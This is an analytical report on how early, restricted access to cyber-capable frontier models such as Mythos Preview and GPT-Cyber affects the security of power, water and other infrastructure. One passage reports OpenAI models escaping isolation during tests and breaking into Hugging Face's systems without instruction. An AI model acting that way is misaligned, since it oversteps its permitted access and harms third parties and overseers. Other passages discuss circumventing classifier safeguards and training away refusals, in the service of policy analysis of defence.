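# Unequal early access to frontier AI models and the cyber vulnerability of critical infrastructure

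## Early access to AI models and how infrastructure is attacked and repaired

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply essential services, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. Computers run most of these systems, and their software contains mistakes, a few of which let an outsider break in, steal data or stop equipment. For decades, only a small number of specialists could find such mistakes and turn them into attacks. By the spring of 2026, frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, could do much of the same work. Their developers began to give these models, or versions with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks, to selected organisations before anyone else, a practice called early access. This creates a lead, which is how long one party has a given level of AI capability before its rivals get it.

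AI developers want the people who maintain important software to use the head start from early access to make repairs. But different people have to carry out several steps before a repair protects a machine in a pumping station, and AI speeds up some of those steps far more than others.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. A typical case dates from the summer of 2026, when researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a model named GPT-5.6-Cyber study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the program code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values into whole numbers. The resulting number could be far too large, which could let a hostile web page reach memory that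 belonged to something else. Google did not know of the flaw, which made it a zero-day, meaning a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

AI has changed discovery more visibly than any other step. Older automated tools mostly run a program on huge numbers of inputs and wait for it to fail, whereas a language model can read the code and reason about what it does. Claude Mythos Preview, a model developed by Anthropic, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video component. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and is used to run firewalls, among other things.

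A flaw does no damage until somebody builds an exploit, a working method of using it to break into or disrupt a system. An exploit often requires more than one flaw. The V8 flaw alone left an attacker inside a walled-off region of memory, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw that led out of it. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious and later to check that the repair works, so a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask a model for the same thing.

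Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that OpenAI's researchers used its November model, GPT-6 Cyber, to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The total was more than five times that of a July study with an earlier model. Linux is a favourable case for finding flaws because anyone can read its source code, whereas much industrial software is proprietary. Keeping source code private now offers less protection than it did, because OpenAI has trained some of its cyber models to analyse compiled programs without it.

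The next step is disclosure, in which the finder confirms that the flaw is real, judges its severity and reports it privately to the software's maker. OpenAI's researchers did this with V8, and Google fixed the flaw and gave it the public catalogue number CVE-2026-15903. People do much of this work, and a long backlog has built up. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

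A patch is a software change that removes a flaw. Models can write patches, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the company's partners were using Mythos Preview for this by June. That month, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also announced tools meant to go beyond finding flaws and automate patching from end to end. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Meserole's testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), added two uses, deciding which flaws to fix first and testing the fixes. How well a model does any of this depends partly on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks.

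The last step in a repair is installing the patch, which protects only the machines that have it. Many attacks use N-days, which are flaws that the maker has fixed but some owners have not yet patched. The period between a patch's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that, in their research, Mythos Preview took hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit, which used to take weeks. Owners therefore have much less time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

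Owners who cannot install a patch immediately can filter hostile traffic before it reaches the machine or watch for signs that someone is exploiting the flaw. AI can help with both, but neither removes the flaw. Until the owner installs the patch, a second party may also find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. The value of finding flaws early depends heavily on how likely rediscovery is, because patching a flaw that no attacker would ever have found adds little safety.

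### Pumps and signals

Much of critical infrastructure relies on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and rail signals. At a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and a small computer compares the reading with the level the operators have chosen and switches the pump's motor on or off. Staff at a remote control centre monitor this pump and many others and can change the settings. A rail signalling system similarly has a control centre and trackside equipment, plus logic that prevents two trains from being given conflicting routes.

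An office laptop can restart overnight to install a patch, and if the patch is faulty, someone loses a morning's work. Operational technology (OT), such as pumps and railway signals, is harder to patch. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says operators must often plan a shutdown days or weeks in advance. Both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and the system may need revalidation afterwards to prove that it still works correctly. For a railway, that means showing that the changed signalling still keeps trains apart. OT also tolerates delay poorly, so security software that slows a controller's responses can itself become a hazard. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

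Age makes this worse, because OT typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, while office components last three to five. A pump controller from 2012 may run an operating system whose maker has stopped issuing patches, which leaves the waterworks with nothing to install when a new flaw is found. The controller may also lack the memory for encryption or other added protection. Often a single vendor supports it, and an operator who installs another company's security product without the vendor's approval can lose that support.

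Operators used to rely on isolation for security. Old control equipment ran on its own wiring with its own protocols, so an intruder on the office network could not reach it. Cheap standard networking has since replaced much of that and added remote access, so an attacker can now use a flaw in ordinary office software to reach a pump.

Physical engineering still offers some defence. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants often have separate safety systems that shut a process down when it passes a set limit, whatever the main controller is doing. An attacker who can break into a controller may also lack the engineering knowledge to cause a disaster. Researchers measure some of the skills an attacker needs on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

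### Closed and open-weight models

A developer can restrict access to a model only if it is closed, meaning that people can use it only through the developer, who can monitor use and cut it off. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is one example. Separate AI systems called classifiers check its traffic, and when they detect a request related to cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no general method of getting round these safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

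Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it or see how people use it, and a user with modest skill can train away its refusals. Open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones. They improve partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warned that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction no longer keeps that level of skill from anyone who has the computers to run the open-weight model.

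### Restricted releases in 2026

Most early access now comes through trusted-access programmes, in which developers give vetted organisations a restricted cyber-capable model. OpenAI started one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The larger change came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI offered its highest tier of vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model modified to refuse fewer requests (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

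On 7 May OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who said the model was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared three levels of access using one published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit, the version for vetted defenders wrote one, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live test system.

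Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June. On 9 June it launched one underlying model under two names, a split that has shaped releases since. The public got Fable 5, with cyber safeguards on, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with them off. A US export-control directive then interrupted access to both, and Anthropic later restored it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users on 10 August. Days earlier it had delayed Astra, a general model that had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme on 6 October. On 5 November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement introduced the company's fourth cyber model of the year, at first for a small group of approved customers. By then, Shao reported, Google was also offering vetted defenders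 Gemini 4 Argon without cyber restrictions.

Selected users in these schemes often get permission more than extra skill. When OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 1.5%. Yet Sol did better on some tests of finding and exploiting flaws. An outsider who gets past a public model's safeguards may therefore immediately gain most of what selected users have, without waiting for a rival developer to catch up.

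### Three kinds of inequality

Debate about early access often merges three gaps, even though one can narrow while another widens. The first is between defenders and attackers, which is the gap developers mean when they speak of giving defenders a head start. The second is between operators. A large power company inside an early access programme and a small water utility outside it are both defenders, but only the power company has the model. The third is between countries, because a government whose companies lead in AI can use the models both to protect its own grid and to break into another country's.

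A measure that narrows one gap can widen another. If a programme secures the largest companies, attackers may turn to operators with weaker defences. Meserole expected such targets to become worth the effort as attacks grew cheaper to automate. The June directive, which was aimed at the gap between countries, cut off the defenders it was supposed to favour. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours open markets, described its purpose as keeping malicious actors from using the models as weapons. In practice, the directive shut out every user, including American and allied defenders.

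### When a gain outlasts the lead

Anthropic said in April that Glasswing was a step towards a "durable advantage" for defenders. On its research blog, it predicted that defenders would benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be "tumultuous". As of June, it also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months. If so, the lead is temporary, and it will have lasting value only if the gains made during it remain after rivals catch up.

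Finding a flaw and patching it on every machine passes this test, whereas stopping an attack during the lead is a real benefit but does not pass by itself. The R Street Institute argues that attackers can only exploit flaws, while defenders can permanently patch them. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so a clean-up loses value unless the same tools keep checking what they write. Patches also have to be installed. Suppose a pump's maker issues a patch three months into a six-month lead, and the waterworks installs it at its next planned stop, in month nine. For the last three of those months, the pump is open to attackers who have equally good models and can study the patch.

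A secret zero-day stops working on a machine once somebody patches the flaw there. But an intruder who has already used it to plant a hidden way back into a utility's network can keep that access after the patch, until the utility finds it.

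## The case that early access protects infrastructure

Supporters of early access want defenders to have a head start because they expect a simultaneous release to help attackers first. If a developer released a strong hacking model to everybody on the same day, a criminal could aim it at a target that evening, while a power company would still have to ask its lawyers, suppliers and control-room engineers whether it may use the model. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that attackers have direct strategic and financial reasons to adopt AI and face fewer obstacles than most defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed in September, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

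### Why a head start should help defenders

The maker of a program has its source code, design documents and records of past bugs, and can attack a test copy as often as it likes, even if the copy crashes. An intruder usually has to work from outside, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm. In *Defense Factory*, an account of how it secures its own systems, OpenAI says defenders' two structural advantages are direct access to their own code and the use of frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software with AI before releasing it.

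Even where attackers can also read or analyse the code, defenders can still test the whole system in its working set-up and change it.

OpenAI tried this on its own systems. More than 250 people used its newest cyber models to search over 100 service areas, as urgently as if an attack were under way. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems, though OpenAI cautions that a repair marked as complete in its records may not have been independently checked after installation. A good deal of human work also remained. About 37% of the findings were duplicates, and staff often had to work out which team owned a system before anyone could repair it.

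*The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, describes a much smaller case. Brockman asked a model to check a personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 weaknesses, many of them probably harmless on their own, and it then fixed them in about an hour. But the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on general release, so the case supports using AI for defence more than early access. The website was also simple and far easier to change than a pumping station.

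Supporters also argue that repairs are permanent, as the R Street Institute says of patches, and Brockman hopes that AI will keep new code from introducing new flaws. OpenAI is training models to write more secure programs and wants to eliminate whole classes of flaws from its own new code. Brockman also expects models' skill in mathematics to make formal verification practical. This means proving that a program does what its specification requires, which has been too laborious for people to do for most software. These are still plans, however, and equipment already in use, such as a pump controller installed in 2012, will keep running its old code.

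Fixing a flaw in widely used software also protects operators who never had access to the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a water utility gets the fix through an ordinary update. If a cloud provider fixes its own servers, the utility has nothing to install. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore credit the developers' programmes with broad benefits for all defenders, although the launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included large technology companies such as Apple, Cisco and Google. The case for infrastructure depends heavily on these indirect benefits, because operators of essential services seem to play a smaller part in the programmes. The benefits are greatest for office computers, browsers and cloud services. A specialised controller from a small vendor benefits only if that vendor, or somebody acting for it, looks for the flaws.

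The last part of the argument is that giving defenders the best model first leaves attackers fewer flaws to find. Suppose the best model can find 100 flaws in a router's software, and the best open-weight model can find 40 of them. The router's maker uses the best model to fix 90, including those 40. Attackers with the open-weight model then find nothing in an updated router. Once they have a model as good as the maker's, they find 10 flaws instead of 100, plus any introduced by newer code. If both sides had started with the same model on the same day, attackers could have used any of the 100 until the maker fixed it.

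Real attackers depend less on the best model than this suggests. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that even "capable mid-tier systems" can give malicious groups a meaningful advantage. That is a good reason to equip defenders quickly, but it also means that withholding the frontier model prevents only some attacks.

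Saxe accepts most of these premises but still opposes restriction. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams at the developers would monitor and block them. If so, a developer could give every defender its best model and block those who misuse it. Saxe and the supporters of early access therefore disagree mainly about how reliably a developer can catch attackers among its customers, since a public release also gives the frontier model to any attacker the monitoring misses.

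### Differential access

In 2025, before Anthropic or OpenAI had launched the programmes described above, IAPS named the strategy "differential access" and set out a method for it. The strategy is to shape who can use AI with advanced hacking skills, and how freely, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Developers already blocked some harmful requests, but IAPS thought they concentrated on what criminals might do with a model and gave too little thought to which defenders needed it. Withholding a model is also risky, because a hostile state might steal it or build its equal, and would then face defenders who had never worked with anything like it.

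IAPS offers developers three options, which become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous.

| Option | When IAPS recommends it | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The model poses a low risk, for example because open-weight models can already do as much | Releases the model openly, or encourages defenders to adopt it with money and early access | Little oversight of misuse |
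| Manage Access | The model poses a medium or fairly high risk | Checks who its users are and gives different groups different permissions | Costly to administer, and may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by Default | The model could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual disclosure process | Admits a few heavily vetted defenders, or runs tests on their behalf | Most defenders get no direct benefit |

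To choose among them, a developer first finds the most difficult hacking task the model can complete. IAPS suggests using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The developer should also consider what others could add to the model, since a better harness can raise its abilities cheaply. Safeguards can lower the level that an ordinary user can reach.

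IAPS would then have the developer assess how important each defender is to other people's security and whether it can use and protect a powerful model. Makers of operating systems and large security firms do well on both counts, and might get nearly full use of a model. A smaller infrastructure supplier or an independent researcher might get permission to write a demonstration exploit, but no help in planning an attack on a named target. Everybody else would get the model with its safeguards on. A water utility can be extremely important but poorly equipped to use and protect a powerful model. Partly for that reason, IAPS wanted strict programmes to favour software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects many others.

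The programmes of 2026 fit the scheme fairly well. One of IAPS's examples of Manage Access was a developer bringing together a small group of trusted companies to remove flaws from software, which closely resembles Glasswing. Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available was nearer to Deny by Default. Its reason, according to *In the Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model*, was that hackers could exploit the model.

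OpenAI chose to give early access to a wider group. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who earn more trust. The company's action plan of the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), has the word "democratizing" in its subtitle. Wider access lets more defenders find and repair flaws, but it also gives thieves more accounts to steal and the developer more users to monitor.

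The choice became harder in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra, which the company had already delayed, met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A literal reading of IAPS's criteria would put such a model under Deny by Default. OpenAI instead planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards, which the IAPS scheme permits if the safeguards work.

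### The defender's window

Brockman's essay bases its argument on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which happened in July according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it.

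Brockman sees the incident as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do in the coming months. The incident alone does not show this, since the models were OpenAI's own and were running with reduced safeguards. Brockman also cites the release by several companies of open-weight models with hacking skills only a few months behind the frontier, and another such model seemed due at the end of August. Brockman believes the internet can become more secure than it has ever been if companies use the time before such skills become common to improve their basic security and equip their staff with AI.

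The essay gives ten steps for doing so. A company should first secure its leaders' support and give its security team an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools. The agent should start with internet-facing systems and known flaws. Later it can help write and test fixes, while people review the changes with serious consequences. Brockman also asks companies to share confirmed findings and fixes so that one company's discovery helps others.

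OpenAI illustrates the window with a graph of cyber ability over time. The curve for frontier models sits above the curve for widely available models, and both climb more and more steeply. A third curve, for defenders, stays flat until they adopt continuous AI-assisted defence, then rises to meet the frontier curve. The window is the area where the defenders' curve is above the curve for widely available models. OpenAI states that the curves are illustrations, so they do not measure how long the window will last.

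It does show what OpenAI means by a lasting gain. The defenders' curve stays high because they keep up with each new frontier model. A utility that repaired its systems once and then stopped would fall behind again, even though the repaired flaws would stay fixed. On this view, much of the advantage lasts only as long as the utility keeps using recent models.

On 27 August many companies adopted the same idea in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which OpenAI published on its website. OODA Loop counted 116 signatories in *We have a limited window*, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated "in the coming months", and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

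According to the summary of the letter in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026), organisations should fix their most dangerous weaknesses and replace outdated systems, and security firms should make AI tools that infrastructure operators can deploy. Its other recommendations are that governments help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get capable defensive AI, and that AI developers provide responsible access and help in using it. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, adds that developers should offer defenders their most capable models for responding to major incidents, and "significant funding, training, and hands-on support".

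Sabin also noted that the signatories had made no commitments and set no deadlines. The published list of signatories includes banks, telecoms companies and dozens of security vendors, but no electricity or water supplier, so the letter is better evidence of what the technology industry thinks than of what utilities can do. Some of the letter's requests were already about to become law in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership*, pointed out that from 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require vulnerabilities to be reported within 24 hours.

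OpenAI went further on 21 October with a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It calls on governments to require AI developers, the services that run models, the companies that build products on them and their users to secure the systems they control. It also seeks more investment in cybersecurity, and describes insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as decades-old problems. The blueprint is more cautious than Brockman, saying that AI can give defenders a "potentially temporary advantage" and that how much of it they keep will depend on what they do while they have it.

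### Access and deployment

IAPS, which originally proposed differential access, also published a useful criticism of how developers were doing it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the developers' programmes concentrate on who may use a model, when the harder task is getting defenders to use it well. To protect a network, staff have to connect the model to their own systems, change how they work, and experiment until the results are reliable. Many operators of essential services lack the people and money for that. Even OpenAI, which had built the models, needed more than 250 people for its own repair drive.

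The memo identifies four more gaps. One is that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved than technology firms, and a developer cannot see the classified intelligence that would show which systems are in most danger. Another is that finding vulnerabilities faster may give attackers more openings if hospitals and utilities cannot keep up with the patches.

Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who compare heavy reliance on models like Mythos to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. The remaining gap is the security of the models themselves. A restricted model is a target for spies and criminals, so the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation have to protect their access to it.

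Supporters partly answer the problem of expertise by arguing that a small operator need not run the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company supplies its models to security firms, which build them into products and services that their customers already use. A hospital could then benefit without hiring an AI specialist. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI's April plan also included reaching smaller infrastructure providers through such intermediaries. The arrangement moves some of the work of preventing misuse to the security firm. It also helps only operators that use such a firm, and IAPS doubts that the firms can keep the service affordable if the models stay expensive.

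The signatories of the August letter recommend a mix of cheap and frontier models. This makes sense because defensive jobs differ. A software maker can run an expensive model over one widely used program and spread the bill across millions of customers, so a price 25 times higher may be well worth paying for a flaw that a cheaper model would miss. A utility that wants a model to read its network records day and night cannot spread the cost this way, and would need a cheaper model for most of the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* also promises $1 billion in subsidised access, with priority for essential services such as water and electricity.

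Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to build on early access, starting with agreements that give federal agencies and infrastructure operators both the best models and cheaper ones. They also propose a separate programme to repair government-owned software, which they say Glasswing does not cover. For equipment that cannot be patched, national laboratories, AI developers and operators would build systems that recommend other protective measures. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt address the right weakness, but they also concede much of the objection, because their proposals make the protection of infrastructure depend on public work that the developers' programmes do not do.

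The developers have a commercial interest in this advice, because defenders who must keep up with every new model must keep paying. OpenAI sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt and markets its Daybreak range as the defence that "the AI era demands". Many of the letter's other signatories, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Brockman says that competitors' tools are worth evaluating too and that speed matters more than the choice of tool, but one of the ten steps is to apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme.

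The argument can still be right even if those making it have a commercial interest. IAPS, which had no model to sell, reached a similar position in 2025, and defenders have the advantages of holding their own code and repairing shared software no matter who points them out. The commercial interest matters more for claims about urgency and results, because much of the evidence for those claims comes from the sellers' own tests and records.

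## The case that a lead of months changes little

Sceptics doubt, for two reasons, that defenders gain much from having a model a few months before everyone else. They argue that attackers can already get much of the same ability from other models, and that intruders usually reach power and water systems through old weaknesses, such as unchanged passwords, that can be exploited without an advanced model. Either reason could hold without the other. For example, even if no other model came close to Mythos Preview, a pump controller with a factory password would be as easy to take over as before.

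### Four hacking tasks

David Mussington led infrastructure security until January 2024 at CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks and essential services. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, Mussington divides the hacking ability that alarmed governments in April into four tasks:

1. spotting a flaw in a short piece of code that somebody has already picked out
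2. scanning a large program to find the pieces worth examining
3. building an exploit, often from several flaws, and testing it until it works
4. carrying out a whole attack, from the first break-in to the final goal.

Mussington argues that open-weight models can already do the first three, or could with a modest harness. In May the US administration was considering compulsory vetting of frontier models before release. Mussington thinks this would control the wrong thing, because what an attacker can do depends on the model, the harness and the computing power together.

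The main evidence is AgentFlow, a research project from April. Its researchers put a mid-range open-weight model in a harness with several cooperating agents and had it search the code of Google's Chrome browser. The system found ten zero-days, all of which Google confirmed. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. Nobody could have told the system where to look, so this is good evidence that open-weight models can scan large programs.

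It is weaker evidence about exploits, since Mussington describes confirmed flaws rather than finished attacks. The same article also reports a result that counts against the argument. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice. Mussington gives no similar count for an open-weight model in a good harness. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of long security tasks published in May, suggests the count would have been low. AI agents had to produce inputs that triggered known flaws in large programs, and the open-weight models succeeded so rarely that the paper omits them from a chart of the results.

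Mussington also makes an exception for industrial equipment. Frontier models completed an average of only 1.3 of 7 steps in realistic simulated attacks on industrial control systems, which Mussington attributes to a lack of specialist knowledge about control protocols and particular vendors' controllers. Mussington expects a better harness to supply that knowledge eventually, and proposes that governments start deploying defences once a model reaches four steps. Mussington therefore thinks defenders of this equipment still have some time, but doubts that restricting one company's model is a good way to use it.

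### The Provos replication

Niels Provos is a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe. In 1998 he added to OpenBSD the code containing the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found, which gave him a personal reason to test Anthropic's claims. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, cites his work as a demonstration that a harness can give commercially available models frontier hacking skills.

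Provos gives his own account in *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026). In the harness, one agent directs several specialist agents and keeps a written log from which each of them can resume the work. An early version, running Anthropic's ordinary Sonnet 4.6 model, identified the OpenBSD flaw but did not prove it. Provos then manually guided another ordinary model, Opus 4.6, until it reliably crashed a test machine.

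Provos improved the harness and ran it on current software, where it found previously unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found one that had been there for eighteen years. An investigation with Anthropic's models cost between $30 and $150. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos concluded that finding flaws is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

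That goes a little too far, because model quality still mattered. A smaller model could not run the harness at all, and Provos switched to the stronger Opus 4.7 to judge how serious GLM's discovery was. The harness also contained much of Provos's expertise, which an ordinary criminal would lack. But a state's hacking unit has people with that expertise, and others can copy a harness once it is published. Both Provos and AgentFlow's researchers published theirs.

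### Searching compared with recognising

Several of the replications that sceptics cite began after Anthropic had announced the flaws. The best known comes from AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and showed it to eight models, most of them small, with an explanation of what the function did. All eight found the flaw. The R Street Institute used this result to argue that restricting access does not keep capable models from attackers and only shuts out defenders who are not selected.

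The result supports a weaker conclusion. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not check whether models could search a whole program, and that no model built a working exploit. AISLE later showed six of the models the repaired version of the function three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports flaws in whatever it sees will also report the real ones, but it would be of little use for searching a large program, where nearly all the code is sound.

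*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested searching more directly. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing a flaw and asked each model eight times to find it. It then repeated the test with only the relevant function. For the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler than the FreeBSD one, the outcome depended on how much of the code the models received.

| Test | What the models received | Result for the OpenBSD flaw |
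|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | The whole file | In 1 of 40 runs, a model gave the right function as its main finding |
| Semgrep | Only the function with the flaw | In 4 of 40 runs, a model identified every part of the mistake, though one of these answers then called the code safe |
| Fort | The function and a hint about the kind of calculation that fails | 1 of 8 models explained the whole flaw, and another came close |

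Finding and exploiting flaws remains difficult even with a good harness. *Ulysses* (2026) reports that its system of the same name, which builds and checks exploits for web applications, could exploit 4 of 25 applications without being told where the flaw was, and 10 when it was told.

Replicating a known flaw is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to search for flaws. The previously unknown flaws that AgentFlow and Provos found are much better evidence, and they show that open-weight models can search. But they don't show how many flaws such a model would miss that Mythos Preview would catch for the same money.

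In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one type of flaw, which lets one user open another's records. An open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and had it look for many types of flaw at once.

### Epoch AI on what Mythos Preview added

In June, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering finding flaws separately from building exploits. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had continued at its earlier pace, a model that good would have appeared around November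 instead of April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

Some people saw no difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to it. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored close to the maximum.

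Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Just as partners began using Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations reported serious flaws at 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already checked the code thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security), reports that Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox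 in April. That number is impressive, but it does not show what an older model would have found on the same budget.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had early access, also found it clearly better at combining several flaws into a working demonstration, which helps prove that a suspected problem is real. Anthropic gave Cloudflare and the other partners free use of the model, so they were not neutral judges.

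The claim that attackers can do without the restricted model was therefore largely right about finding flaws in the spring of 2026, but wrong about building exploits. A software maker outside Project Glasswing could find many of its flaws with an ordinary model, though with more false alarms. An attacker without Mythos Preview lacked a reliable way to turn those flaws into break-ins, which was harder to replace. On this evidence, withholding the model hindered attackers more than it hindered the defenders who were left out.

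The gap has since narrowed. By the summer, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed an entire simulated network attack. On average, though, it completed 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Old weaknesses that need no frontier model

The second reason for doubt concerns infrastructure more directly. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months. Yet most of their advice was ordinary maintenance, such as disconnecting systems that need not be online, installing patches faster, dealing with equipment that its maker no longer supports, tightening passwords and access rights, and rehearsing for a break-in. The agencies said these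 actions "are not new, but are now urgent". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* observed that the guidance had been largely the same for decades.

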